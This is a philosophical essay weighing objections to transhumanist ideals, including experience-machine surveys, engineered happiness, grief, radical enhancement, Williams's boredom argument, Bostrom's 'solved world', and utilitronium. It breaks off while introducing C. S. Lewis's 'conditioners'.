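De Brigard's prison result is often quoted, but it reveals little about how much people value reality, since most of us would do a great deal to stay out of prison. The Monaco result is more informative because the life on offer was both real and luxurious. If people cared only about reality and pleasure, nearly all of them should have taken it, but half stayed where they were. De Brigard concluded that people prefer whatever life they are used to. In a recent chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard adds aversion to risk as another reason for refusing the machine.

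But preferring a familiar life is not always a bias. The philosopher Basil Smith pointed out that anyone who left De Brigard's machine would lose the people and places she knew, and that it is reasonable to want to keep them. Nebel similarly argued that we can have reason to preserve what we already value. Weijers's 2019 results fit this view, because the share choosing the machine rose by 26 percentage points once friends and family were out of reach in either case. Much of the attachment to reality therefore seems to be attachment to the people who happen to be there.

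Many people also refuse the machine for reasons that Nozick asked them to ignore. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that about a third of those who turned down the original offer in Weijers's study rejected some part of the story; some, for instance, worried that the machine would break. Others said they had responsibilities to their families. When Guido Löhr tested philosophers in 2018, they were hardly better than anyone else at ignoring such reasons.

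Rowland's result is the best evidence left for Nozick. When happiness was equal, 73 of 81 people chose reality over the machine for Boris. An objection in the encyclopedia is that Rowland didn't let them give the hedonist's answer, that the two lives were equally good. That is a flaw, but Rowland did ask everyone to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. If most had been indifferent, about half should have picked the machine.

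If people can choose reality without giving up any happiness, even someone who is nearly sure hedonism is true might choose it in case hedonism is false. The experiment therefore shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much.

In *Red or Blue Pill?*, an experiment by the economists Arrieta and Bolte (2023), participants chose whether another person, Alex, would receive two books with real handwritten notes from their authors or the same books with fake notes. Alex wanted the real ones but might never learn which he had received. *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, Arrieta's summary of the research, reports that 42% of participants treated welfare as independent of what the person believes, 22% as depending only on beliefs, and 29% as depending on both. So about seven in ten thought the facts mattered to how well someone's life goes, even if the person might never discover them.

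Everyday usage points more towards hedonism. *Happiness and well-being* (Kneer and Haybron, 2024) found that people's judgments of whether someone is "happy", "doing well" or has a "good life" depend far more on the person's state of mind than on outward conditions.

Together, the surveys suggest that most people would give up some happiness for a real life, but that many would accept an unreal one if it were pleasant enough or if their friends had already left the real one. These results still count against hedonism, which implies that reality has no value of its own for the person living in it, but they are much weaker than the decisive refutation that textbooks used to find in Nozick's story.

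### Happier people in the real world

Pearce first replies that raising a person's happiness set point doesn't put them in an experience machine. They would live in the same town, with the same friends, and would know as much about them as before. He adds that cheerful people today tend to have full social lives, while depressed people withdraw. If engineered happiness works the same way, raising it could bring people into closer contact with reality.

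His second reply is less convincing. He says that mathematicians want their proofs to be true, but a sculpture's beauty depends entirely on how people respond to it, so we may as well see more beauty in everything. The brain also helps create the colours we see, and nobody would refuse a cure for colour-blindness on the grounds that grass is not really green. This may be right about beauty, but the Council's examples were love and grief, and whether your friend is dead does not depend on how you respond.

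Pearce's proposal is more like a pill than an experience machine. In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% of people would accept a short version of the machine, but 53% would take an "experience pill" that had similar effects on their feelings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the pill changes a person's mood without changing what she perceives, so it raises a different question from the choice between reality and illusion. People who refuse the pill are choosing feelings that suit the situation over feelings that are merely pleasant.

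Nozick himself thought such feelings important. He later concluded that we want "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to". Someone who felt delighted at her brother's bankruptcy could lack this even if she were right about every fact in her life.

The philosopher Mark Walker (2011) offers a more modest plan than Pearce's. In *Happy-people-pills for all*, he proposes to study "hyperthymic" people, who are naturally far more cheerful than average, and to develop a drug that gives others the same temperament. His example is a woman whose husband had died of cancer and who had lost her job, all within a year. When she went to a psychiatrist for advice about her grieving son, he found her "sad, yes, but still upbeat". She told him that she had been happy all her life for no good reason.

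The Council would presumably find that last remark worrying. But this woman knew what had happened to her, was sad about it, and noticed that her son needed help. It would be unkind, and probably false, to say that she had not really loved her husband. If her cheerfulness was not fraudulent, it is hard to see why the same temperament would be fraudulent if a pill produced it.

*In Praise of Bio-Happiness* (Walker, 2006) distinguishes several meanings of "happy". Being happy *about* something, such as a treaty on global warming, involves judging that it is good, while a happy mood need not be about anything. Walker imagines one pill that brightens moods and another that makes people judge their own lives more favourably. He doubts that either effect would often occur without the other in practice, though he notes that a slave might often be in a good mood without judging her life to be good.

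The truthfulness objection applies much more strongly to the pill that changes judgements. If the slave took it, she would come to believe, wrongly, that her life was going well. A brighter mood would give her no false belief unless it also changed how she saw her situation. That could happen, which is why the title of Walker (2013), *Happy-People-Pills for All*, refers to drugs that copy the hyperthymic temperament rather than "happy pills" that distort thinking.

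Walker also argues that happiness helps people achieve more in work, love and virtue. If so, even someone who thinks achievement matters more than pleasure has a reason to want the pills. But his evidence is about people who were already happy, and a drug that copied their moods might not copy their energy or their need for only five or six hours of sleep. Walker acknowledges research suggesting that the very happiest people do not do best in everything, and says this would at most be a reason to aim for slightly less happiness.

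### Does grief have to hurt?

Bostrom's definition of emotional capacity includes responding appropriately to events and other people, so someone in constant bliss would have lost much of that capacity, however much they enjoyed themselves. This is a good answer to critics who think transhumanists want nothing but pleasure. But it does not show that a technology would improve both enjoyment and the ability to respond appropriately, and it leaves open which responses are appropriate.

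Pearce considers this question by imagining that a bus kills him. He would want the news to make his friends less happy, since otherwise he would find it hard to think of them as friends, but he would not want them to suffer. He argues that anyone who values his friends should ask for no more than a temporary fall in their wellbeing, such as a drop from 15 to 11 on the table's scale.

This settles what Pearce may fairly ask of his friends, but the Council asked what those friends have reason to feel. A dying mother may hope that her children won't grieve for long, but they may still have good reason to grieve.

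People who disagree about whether engineered happiness fits events probably have different ideas of what makes a feeling fit. One idea is that feelings only need to match the order of events from worse to better, so that a friend's death feels much worse than an ordinary day and a wedding feels better. People already differ in their usual mood, and we don't usually think cheerful people misjudge everything that happens to them. If the right order is enough, then the moods David Pearce proposes, which rise and fall but always stay pleasant, can fit events as well as ours do.

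The other idea is that some feelings must be painful to fit the situation. Suppose someone learns of her friend's death and feels better than we do at our weddings. She may understand that something bad has happened, cancel her plans, and comfort the family. But we would naturally say that she is not grieving, because part of grieving is being pained by the loss. On this view, Pearce's scale becomes a problem once even its lowest point is painless.

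Pearce calls our sense of what is appropriate biased, because evolution selected our emotions for spreading genes, whether or not they fitted the facts. This is partly right, since people tend to return to their set point, or usual mood, whether they have married or been widowed. Critics therefore can't assume that natural moods reflect how a life is going. But if evolution has distorted our sense that grief should hurt, it may equally have distorted our sense that pleasure is good, which Pearce relies on throughout.

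### Which kinds of happiness the objection rules out

The objection is strongest against constant bliss, which Pearce doesn't want either. A woman who felt equally wonderful whatever happened could not be glad of her friend's success or sorry for his illness in any sense that he would recognise. A strict hedonist could still say that such a life is good for her, but would have to worry that she might neglect her children. The same objection applies to drugs that make people approve of their lives regardless of the facts, because they remove one of the main ways people notice that something needs to change.

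As the Council says, the objection does not rule out treating depression. It also allows a modestly higher set point for happiness, of the kind Walker proposes, provided that people can still feel sad and see clearly what is happening to them. The objection then suggests what to check before anyone approves such a drug, such as whether a person who takes it still notices when her husband is unhappy and still regrets treating someone badly.

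An experience machine deprives a person of real friends and real achievements, which most people count as a loss even if she never finds out. But for someone in constant pain, or with nobody left outside the machine, the loss could be worth accepting. Nozick himself did not object to a temporary visit.

Pearce's long-term hope is the hardest case. A believer in objective goods such as friendship might think that a life without painful grief lacks something valuable, but still prefer it to ours because everything else in it is so much better. A preference theorist cannot yet judge, because no one fully understands both lives. Pearce accepts that superintelligence should perhaps come first, so that we understand what we are doing before we try to change our moods radically. He also admits that a society could settle into a comfortable state and never leave it for a better one. The President's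 Council on Bioethics similarly fears that people who are always content will have no reason to attempt anything difficult.

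## The objection that the best human goods depend on human limits

The Council's fear that contented people will attempt nothing difficult is part of a wider worry, because much of what we admire in people seems to depend on difficulty or risk. Courage requires danger, and a climb is only an achievement if the climber might have failed. Technology that removed danger and the possibility of failure might remove courage and achievement too, even if everyone's happiness were genuine.

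The political theorist Francis Fukuyama holds that our best qualities depend on how we respond to pain and death. Falao (2016), in *From Humanity to Posthumanity*, doubts that Fukuyama would therefore want to introduce more disease to make people more compassionate, and asks how anyone could know that we have the right amount now. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, who has written two books against radical enhancement, agrees that disease causes too much misery to be worth keeping for the goodness it inspires. He is more worried that much greater abilities would stop us from caring about the people and activities that matter to us now.

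### Two ways to value an enhancement

Agar supports moderate enhancement, so he needs to explain why a small improvement can be good and a much larger one bad. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) he distinguishes two ideals, which the academic John Danaher explains in *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014). Under the objective ideal, the value of an enhancement depends on how much it improves a capacity, and further improvement never makes a person worse off. The first 400 extra years of life might be worth more than the next 400, but the next 400 do no harm. Under the anthropocentric ideal, the value of an enhancement is judged by human standards, and a person can have too much of it. A hundred extra IQ points might make your life better while five hundred made it worse.

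Agar thinks both standards are legitimate. He objects that transhumanists such as Ray Kurzweil and Max More use only the objective one, because they think of human capacities mainly as tools for getting other things.

Agar uses an example from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre to distinguish external goods from internal ones. A good chess player may win prize money, which is an external good because it is only a product of her success. She also enjoys planning an attack and working out an endgame, and these are internal goods because they are part of playing chess. An implant that let her calculate like a computer might win her more money. But according to Agar, she would lose the experience the champion Garry Kasparov had of developing his talent over many years.

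Agar also offers an explanation for why superhuman feats don't interest many people. He thinks we care about an activity when we can imagine fairly accurately what it is like to do it, which he calls veridical engagement. Haile Gebrselassie ran the 2008 Berlin marathon in 2:03:59, and ordinary runners can imagine a faster version of their own effort. Tiny robots that carried oxygen in the blood might let people sprint for fifteen minutes at a time, and we might then need a 262-mile race to test such runners. Agar expects us to find that race less exciting. Similarly, an amateur can learn from Kasparov's notes because Kasparov once played about as badly as the amateur does. Nobody can imagine examining 200 million positions a second, as IBM's Deep Blue did when it beat Kasparov in 1997.

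In *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014), Danaher objects that this argument explains what interests us but doesn't show what is good for us. He also sees no great difficulty in imagining the long race, since he can imagine sprinting and can imagine running for a very long time, and the race only combines the two.

A more recent example from chess poses a problem for Agar's argument. When DeepMind's program AlphaZero began winning with strange attacks that sacrificed pieces in 2017, grandmasters studied its games with delight, though none of them could calculate as it did. They seem to have engaged with the ideas in its games without being able to imagine how it found them.

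Agar accepts that people who became superhuman might discover new goods, as children do when they grow up. He claims only that those goods give us little reason to change now.

### Species-relativism

In his earlier book, *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar defends a more general claim he calls species-relativism, which holds that members of one species may rightly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. He illustrates this with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace people with emotionless "pod people" who are satisfied with their lives and glad to be rid of their feelings. Agar does not think their lives are objectively bad, but he thinks it would be a mistake for a human to become one, even if she knew she would be glad of it afterwards.

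Danaher reconstructs the argument in Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011). Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. People should do what promotes or honours their values, and should not do what might fail to.
2. What members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another.
3. Radical enhancement may create beings who are no longer human.
4. So it may create beings whose experiences have no value for humans.
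5. So we should not pursue it.

The argument depends heavily on the word "might" in its first premise. Agar relies on the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that a small chance of a terrible outcome can be enough reason to hold back. Danaher, following the philosopher Neil Manson, points out that the principle is only a template until someone says which harms count, how good the evidence must be and what the remedy is. The choice of harms matters a great deal here, because refusing enhancement also risks something terrible if Ord is right that a future of unaltered humans would be a large loss.

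The third premise matters less than it seems to. Agar defines a species as a population whose members can breed with one another, and he expects radical enhancement to create barriers to this. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, doubts that it would. Ageless people might prefer to marry each other, as rich people in Hollywood do, but they could still have children with the rest of us. In any case, Agar's worries about a very long-lived woman, such as whether she would drift away from the people she loves, would be the same if she were still human by his definition.

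The central idea is that people should choose by the values they have. Agar (2014) writes in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* that neither posthumans nor chimpanzees are objectively inferior, but that becoming either would be bad for him, given what he cares about. Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, finds the comparison with apes persuasive, because few people take much joy in picking lice out of each other's hair, and posthumans may feel the same about human pleasures.

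### Is this only a defence of what we are used to?

Falao thinks Agar's argument is circular. As he reads it, Agar starts from the fact that we are human, adds that radical enhancement would take away experiences humans value, and concludes that we should stay human. A posthuman could use the same reasoning to argue that it is better to be posthuman.

The charge of circularity does not quite succeed. Falao has found a missing premise, that people should choose by their own values, and Danaher's version of the argument includes it. With that premise, the conclusion no longer just repeats the starting point. Agar can also accept that posthumans would have reason to stay as they are, just as he accepts that chimpanzees do.

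One reply is that our present values may not favour staying within human limits. In a 2007 exchange reported by Falao, Bostrom argued that we cannot fully realise some of our values without posthuman capacities. Nearly everyone wants to stay healthy, for example, and Agar himself counted the elimination of horrible diseases as a value for everyone. Bostrom replied that people without such diseases would live for about a thousand years. Blackford similarly suggests that chafing at human limits may be part of human nature.

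Agar's best answer in that exchange is that some values are properly local. Parents love their own child more than other children, even cleverer or stronger ones, and nobody thinks they should exchange their child for one of those. G. A. Cohen makes a similar point about preserving what we already have reason to cherish.

A review of Agar's *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that Agar may merely be protecting the familiar. It compares him to the Romans who feared the early Christians and the segregationists in the American South who feared integration, because they too thought their fundamental values were under threat. The comparison is a little unfair, since segregation was wrong mainly for what it did to other people, and Agar is asking what would be good for the person who changes. But people do often predict badly what life will be like after a change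 they dread. The review adds that if our descendants were brilliant enough to find our hardest problems boring, they could presumably find harder ones.

Davies (2017), in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, defends part of the argument without appealing to species. He imagines a young radical who fears growing up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father. She would still be human, but she has reason to resist the change because of how much her present values matter to her.

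Davies thinks this reasoning is most plausible about relationships. If a woman greatly enhanced her intellect and her husband did not, she might come to enjoy his company only as adults enjoy the company of children. Agar fears that even a couple who enhanced together would develop different interests. Davies sees no particular reason to expect that, since two people who love Bach might both move on to more complex music, and very clever people can still enjoy food, sex and travel with less clever people. He concludes that the risk gives many people a reason for caution, but a large enough benefit could outweigh it. Someone who has few attachments or dislikes who she is may have no such reason.

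A slow change would not necessarily remove the risk. Davies describes a couple in love who enter politics and, over many years, end up staying together only for appearances. By then neither of them minds, but if they could have foreseen this at the start, they would have had good reason to prevent it. Agar makes the same point with dementia, which is worth preventing however gradually it comes. His comparison is less convincing because people disagree about whether becoming posthuman is bad, while everyone agrees that dementia is.

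Agar also replies to Bostrom's comparison with growing up. Most children want to become adults, he says, so their parents can reasonably forbid choices that their adult selves would regret. An adult who doesn't want to become posthuman need not defer to a possible future self who would think her marriage or her love of Jane Austen worthless. This is right, but it leaves open whether she should want to become posthuman.

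### The boredom of Elina Makropulos

Long life raises a different problem, because a person might keep all her values but run out of satisfying ways to act on them. The philosopher Bernard Williams made this argument in a 1973 paper about Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek. As Danaher tells the story in *Would Immortality Be Desirable* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2012), Elina's father gives her an elixir when she is 42, and she stays at that biological age for another 300 years. At 342, she can take it again or let herself die. She is bored with everything and chooses to die.

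Williams thought that we need categorical desires to keep us going. These are desires, such as wanting to finish a book or see a daughter grow up, that give you a reason to live until they are satisfied. Many other desires assume that you will be alive. If you expect to be here tomorrow, you want breakfast, but breakfast is not why you want to be here. Elina has no categorical desires left.

Williams thought anyone who lived forever would face a dilemma. If Elina's character stays the same, only so many things can matter to her, and eventually they will all have happened. If her character keeps changing, she will always have new interests, but it becomes doubtful whether the woman with those interests is still Elina, or whether Elina today has any reason to want that woman's life. According to The Philosophers' Magazine, Williams expected boredom even in good physical circumstances, so better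 medicine would not prevent it.

John Martin Fischer replied in a 1994 paper, *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad*, that Williams had overlooked repeatable pleasures. Some pleasures exhaust themselves; if you climb a mountain to prove that you can, for example, you have no need to prove it again. But people return to good meals, sex, music and prayer all their lives, and do not tire of them if they leave enough time in between. Bostrom makes a similar case for tea in a passage that the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. He suggests that the 162,330th cup, on your 200th birthday, may be as good as one you drank a century earlier.

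Williams could answer that tea makes a life pleasant without giving anyone a reason to prolong it. That may be true for some people, but most of the very old hospital patients in Bostrom's evidence would give up little or none of their remaining time for better health, and presumably not all of them were pursuing great projects. Many people seem to need no better reason to live than the expectation of enjoying tomorrow with people they like.

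Forgetting would also help prevent boredom, since a novel you last read ninety years ago is almost new. Yet Agar shares Glannon's worry about memory and identity in very long lives. If they are right, the forgetting that kept Elina from boredom might also mean she was no longer the same person. The Notre Dame reviewer suggests that enhancement could strengthen memory too, but then she would remember the novel and might be bored by it. A long-lived person would need to forget plots but remember friends, roughly as people do now.

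A. G. Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's conclusion. Some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. The argument seems right about an immortality that no one could end, but it has much less force against the long lives that most transhumanists want. A person who could stop when she liked, as Elina did after three centuries, would not be making that bet.

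Another argument, from Agar, is that very long lives would be dull because people would become too frightened to go out. If a trip to the cinema carries a one in ten million chance of death, the expected loss is about two minutes of life for someone with forty years to live, about fifty-three minutes for someone with a thousand, and more than four hours for someone with five thousand, which is a lot to give up for a film. Davies replies that hardly anyone thinks about risk like this, since young people already have the most years to lose and don't tend to stay at home.

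### When nobody needs our help

Agar rejects the argument that we need superhuman minds to cure diseases or advance science, because he thinks we can get these external goods in other ways. The obvious way is to build machines that do the work while we remain as we are. But if the machines did all of it, we might have nothing useful left to do.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that we develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the enormous wealth it produces. In this "solved world", human labour is obsolete and no practical purpose requires our efforts, a condition he calls "post-instrumentality".

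In a review of *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom divides the problem in two. One part, shallow redundancy, means that nobody needs a job. Bostrom considers this fairly easy to deal with and recommends a culture that teaches people to enjoy hobbies, nature, art, sport and conversation. Hammerton finds this part persuasive, partly because Bostrom describes past societies that had something like it.

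Deep redundancy means that effort is unnecessary even in our spare time. People who don't need to work can still go to the gym to get fit, but in a solved world tiny robots could condition their bodies while they slept. They could study Italian, but an AI could edit the language into their brains overnight. They could bring up their children, but a machine might do it better, with endless patience and no need for sleep. In each case, the technology would remove the practical reason we now have to make the effort.

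Alexander presents Bostrom's answers as a series of offers to people with increasingly strict standards. The table below follows his order and adds a difficulty for each answer.

| What a person might insist on | What a solved world could offer | A difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never being bored | Bliss of many kinds, a new one for each walk in the woods | The feelings may not respond to anything real |
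| Something worth attending to | Art and science, with a greatly enhanced ability to appreciate them | A person who lives long enough may run out of deep truths |
| Excitement and the chance of failure | Games, or climbing Everest without help | Perfect prediction could spoil the contest |
| Making a difference to somebody | A friend who pledges to be sad unless you reach the summit | The friend created the need on purpose |
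| Making a difference that nobody arranged | Religious observance, or honouring a grandmother who asked her descendants to remember her | There may be few such tasks, and some depend on faith |

Bostrom calls a purpose artificial if someone creates it to give themselves or others something to do, and natural otherwise. An AI could design artificial purposes that fully challenged our enhanced abilities. A grandmother's wish that her family remember her, for example, gives them a natural purpose, and a robot that lit a candle on her birthday would not fulfil her wish.

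Some philosophers would say such a life still lacked meaning. On Thaddeus Metz's theory, which Bostrom discusses, a meaningful life has to be directed towards the good in a way that produces some of it. People in a solved world could not meet that condition if machines had already produced everything worth producing. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good, which people would have more opportunity to do than they have now. He also thinks pleasure and beauty could make up for a lack of meaning.

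Hammerton's main criticism is that Bostrom does not finish either argument. To show that beauty could compensate for lost meaning, Bostrom would need to explain how to weigh the two, and he does not. He also describes a theory on which people in a solved world could have meaningful lives, but does not defend it systematically against rival theories. Other readers had the same complaint, including one quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, who says that Bostrom builds up to his central question and then runs out of time.

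Agatonović (2025) rejects the whole approach, arguing that Bostrom overlooks how closely meaning and value in human life are tied to work, through which people have traditionally realised themselves. If "work" means paid employment, this is hard to believe, since children and pensioners often have meaningful lives, and so did some aristocrats. If it means effort that somebody needs, the claim is much more plausible, but then it is close to Metz's condition, which Bostrom has at least tried to answer.

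### Designing a future with something to do

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who shares many transhumanist hopes, treats this as a design problem. In *Fun Theory*, a series of essays from 2008 and 2009, he asks what a good future would need to contain for people to enjoy living in it year after year. He thinks many utopias fail because their writers imagine the relief of escaping today's troubles but not the ordinary days that would follow.

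His first requirement is challenge. He thinks we should get rid of tedious work to make room for better work, but not try to eliminate difficulty itself, just as nobody would improve a video game by adding a button that wins it.

Yudkowsky also wants novelty. He discusses a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has altered his own mind so that he loves carving table legs, and has made 162,329 of them. Yudkowsky finds this a sad way to spend eternity. Learning is fun, but nobody can have the same insight twice, so learning uses up the fun available. He proposes that people gradually become more intelligent, since a better mind can understand many more things worth discovering.

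Someone who keeps growing avoids Elina's boredom but faces the other half of Williams's dilemma, because they may eventually have little in common with the person who started. Agar similarly fears that a person who could always improve would never reach the settled period we call adulthood. Davies compares this to walking along a beach that gets slightly better the further you go. You could walk forever, but most people would at some point decide that a spot was good enough and sit down.

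Yudkowsky's third requirement is that people's choices have lasting effects on others they care about. What happens in a game usually makes no difference once it is over, so a life of nothing but excellent games would be a series of disconnected episodes. He also notes that powerful helpers can make people's choices matter less, as in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, where the lion Aslan does so much that the children have little left to do. He suggests that a superintelligence might do better to give people a world with improved, stable rules and then mostly not intervene.

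### Does a challenge kept on purpose do the same work?

Skill and effort largely keep their value when difficulty becomes optional. Climbers still climb mountains that a helicopter could take them up, because being flown there doesn't count as climbing. People grow tomatoes that they could buy more cheaply, and they still hold chess tournaments almost thirty years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. The difficulty in all these cases is real, even though the person could have avoided it.

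Alexander suspects that a solved world would still ruin many sports. If scientists could predict exactly how much you would lift after two years of perfect training, a weightlifting contest would only show who had missed a session, perhaps because of a funeral. That would spoil much competition, but not every kind of challenge. For example, the crossword in today's newspaper is still fun to do even though someone has already solved it.

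Danger is harder to keep on purpose. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where the machines would not step in, so that a climber who fell into a crevasse would die. Alexander asks what should happen if she changes her mind and calls for help. If someone will always come, she doesn't face the danger she came for, but if nobody will, other people must let her die for the sake of her sense of achievement when they could save her without effort. Mountain rescuers today sometimes fail to reach a climber, but they don't withhold help for that reason.

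The need to be useful is even harder to satisfy with artificial challenges. A firefighter might learn that her town has been lighting the fires itself, in empty buildings, to give her something to do. Her skill and bravery were real, but she was mistaken in thinking that she was protecting people. She would have reason to feel cheated, much as people in the experience machine would if they found out. If the town told her beforehand, she would not be deceived, but she would lose most of her reason for fighting the fires.

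A friend who promises to be sad unless you climb Everest is like the town. Football supporters are different because they want their team to win out of love for the team, and did not take up football to give the players a purpose. A goal matters to them even though the rules of the game are arbitrary. So a need can be real without being practical, as long as people would have it even if it gave no one a purpose.

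Many of the needs people have of each other can only be met by a particular person. Davies points out that someone who wants her partner's companionship does not want the same thing from whoever could supply it most efficiently. A boy who wants his grandmother to read to him may not want a better reader, so she can still have a role even when one is available. But his preference could change, and she could find it hard to compete with a machine that could read for as long as he wanted and always chose a story he liked.

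## The objection that the future would be governed by an alien, abstract morality

A civilisation with superintelligent AI might be able to choose one theory of the good and apply it to everything within reach. Critics fear that nobody alive today would recognise the result as good. Such a theory would have to settle, for example, what would make a machine better than a grandmother at reading to a boy, and whether it matters that he prefers her. People now settle such questions piecemeal, by habit and argument, and few ever get to apply one theory to everybody else.

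### Why theories that agree today come apart

In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), Scott Alexander explains how this could happen. He starts from a statistical fact about qualities that usually go together. For example, people with strong arms tend to have strong grips, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip.

Suppose both kinds of strength follow bell curves in a city of a million people, with a correlation of 0.9. The person with the strongest arm will be about 4.9 standard deviations above the average for arms. His expected grip is only

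$$0.9 \times 4.9 \approx 4.4$$

standard deviations above the average for grips, and about five people in the city will have a stronger one than that.

Which countries rank as happiest also depends on the measure. Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when people report how meaningful they find their lives. Alexander thinks we seldom notice the difference because we learn the word "happy" from easy cases. A child hears that a millionaire who spends his days surfing and playing with his children is happy, and that a prisoner in chronic pain is not. Several meanings of "happy" fit both examples, so two adults can agree about almost everyone they meet and discover only when they compare Finland with Costa Rica that they mean different things.

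He believes that moral theories are like this. They all agree with ordinary judgments, such as that stealing from the poor is wrong. He compares them to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share the track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so any of their trains will do on that stretch, but further along the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. He says that utilitarianism taken far enough would mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, and that a religious morality might mean spending all our time singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

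Alexander admits that the comparison with strength understates how far moral views can diverge. The man with the strongest arm still has an excellent grip, whereas a religious believer would find a universe of euphoric nerve tissue abominable, not just second best.

Technology takes us past the point where different moral views agree in practice, because it lets people pursue one good very precisely. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill point out that hedonists and preference theorists both want to cure diseases, though neither thinks health is good in itself. Once everyone is healthy and rich, people will turn to whatever they value for its own sake, and the two groups will want different things. They compare moral reflection to a walk. People who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together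 after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. So our present agreement is weak evidence that we would agree about a radically altered future.

### Three futures and three theories

In one imagined civilisation, everybody feels the same intense bliss all the time and wants almost nothing. In a second, people have deep friendships, make discoveries and bring up children, but they also fail, quarrel and grieve. In a third, engineers have edited everyone to want exactly the modest life they have. A woman there sweeps the same courtyard every morning in an ordinary mood. She wants to sweep it, and would still want to if she knew all about the engineers.

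The scores below are invented, with 100 as the maximum.

| Theory | Uniform bliss | Rich lives with hardship | People edited to want what they have |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonism | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| Preference theory | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Objective list theory | 10 | 90 | 30 |

Each theory ranks a different future first. Bliss does badly on preference theory because its people want almost nothing, so they have few wants to satisfy. Some preference theorists would also rank the edited civilisation lower, because they think desires implanted by engineers should not count. They would then have to explain why desires that come from parents, advertising and evolution do count.

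Most readers probably prefer the middle column. That may be because friendship and discovery are good in themselves, but the middle column also looks most like our own lives, so status quo bias could produce the same preference.

### Utilitronium

Utilitronium is hypothetical matter organised to produce as much wellbeing as possible per unit of resources. People often call it hedonium when the wellbeing is pleasure.

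1. Only wellbeing matters, and wellbeing consists in pleasure.
2. A pleasure counts equally, whoever or whatever feels it.
3. Twice as much pleasure is twice as good, however much there is already.
4. Human beings spend most of their energy on other things, such as digesting lunch and remembering where they left their keys.
5. So if some other arrangement of matter could get more pleasure from the same energy, it would be better to have that arrangement instead of human beings.

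Many utilitarians reject at least one of the five steps. Preference utilitarians, for example, reject step 1, and others doubt that value grows without limit. People who like the idea of vast numbers of simulated lives usually imagine the simulated people learning things, making art and falling in love. But these activities use energy, and someone who accepts all five steps would have to cut any part of them that did not produce enough pleasure to justify the energy it used.

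Two people who accept every step could still disagree about nearly everything the resulting universe should contain. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that the two would need to settle which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. There may be a vast range of possible experiences that no human has had, and shared human tastes give little guidance in choosing among them.

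Most people recoil from utilitronium, perhaps partly because of its name. *Will Welfareans get to experience the future* proposes calling such beings "Welfareans", because "hedonium" sounds like a thing rather than somebody who matters. A fair test is to imagine a crowd of beings, each feeling better than any human ever has, instead of a grey substance. Many people will then feel less disgust.

It is harder to dismiss the objection that a universe of utilitronium might contain no friendship or knowledge, and that people like us would have to make way for it. The engineers might also have the wrong theory of consciousness, in which case they would replace everybody with machinery that felt nothing, and nobody would be left to notice the mistake.

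Alexander's explanation is that most of us want to follow all the train lines at once, so a future that goes very far along any one of them seems repugnant. If so, our repugnance is a sign that a future of utilitronium lacks something we care about, though it does not prove that we are right to care. Our reaction also seems to depend on what the utilitronium would replace. Many people who would be appalled to see it replace humanity might not mind if it filled one distant galaxy that nobody else wanted.

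### Minds whose goals mean nothing to us

A future could also go wrong by serving minds that have no real wellbeing. *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this possibility. We cannot easily tell whether a posthuman very unlike us is happy, so we might count it as happy whenever it gets what its "reward function" favours. By that standard, a "paperclipper", an imaginary AI that aims only to make paperclips, would be happy in a universe full of them. The post's even simpler example is an electrical switch with one position labelled "pleasure" and the other "pain", and hardly anybody would care which way it pointed.

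The writer concludes that experiences matter to the extent that they resemble human ones, and worries that competition would make posthumans less and less like us, until they pursued goals we have no reason to value. The writer admits that measuring consciousness by likeness to oneself has ugly implications, such as that an American should think someone in sub-Saharan Africa slightly less conscious than a fellow American.

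A commenter replies that if we were a species without humour and somebody invented it, many of us would wrongly think it worthless. The writer answers that a world in which nobody valued humour would be acceptable. The commenter then asks about aliens who cannot feel anything like our pain and therefore see nothing bad in human torture.

The second example is a much bigger problem for the writer. Few people think torture would be any less bad for its victim if the onlookers were built differently, though a missing pleasure is easy to dismiss. The commenter treats likeness to humans as evidence that a mind feels something, which is better than treating it as a measure of how much its feelings matter. Both agree that a satisfied reward function is not enough, so the warning about paperclippers still applies.

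### Lewis's conditioners

C. S. Lewis raised a different worry in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), about the people who would do the remaking. He believed in an objective morality, which he called the Tao and thought he could find in all the great cultures. He imagined that science would one day master human nature, and that a small group within one generation, the "conditioners", would then decide what all later generations valued. This would mean "the rule of a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions of men".

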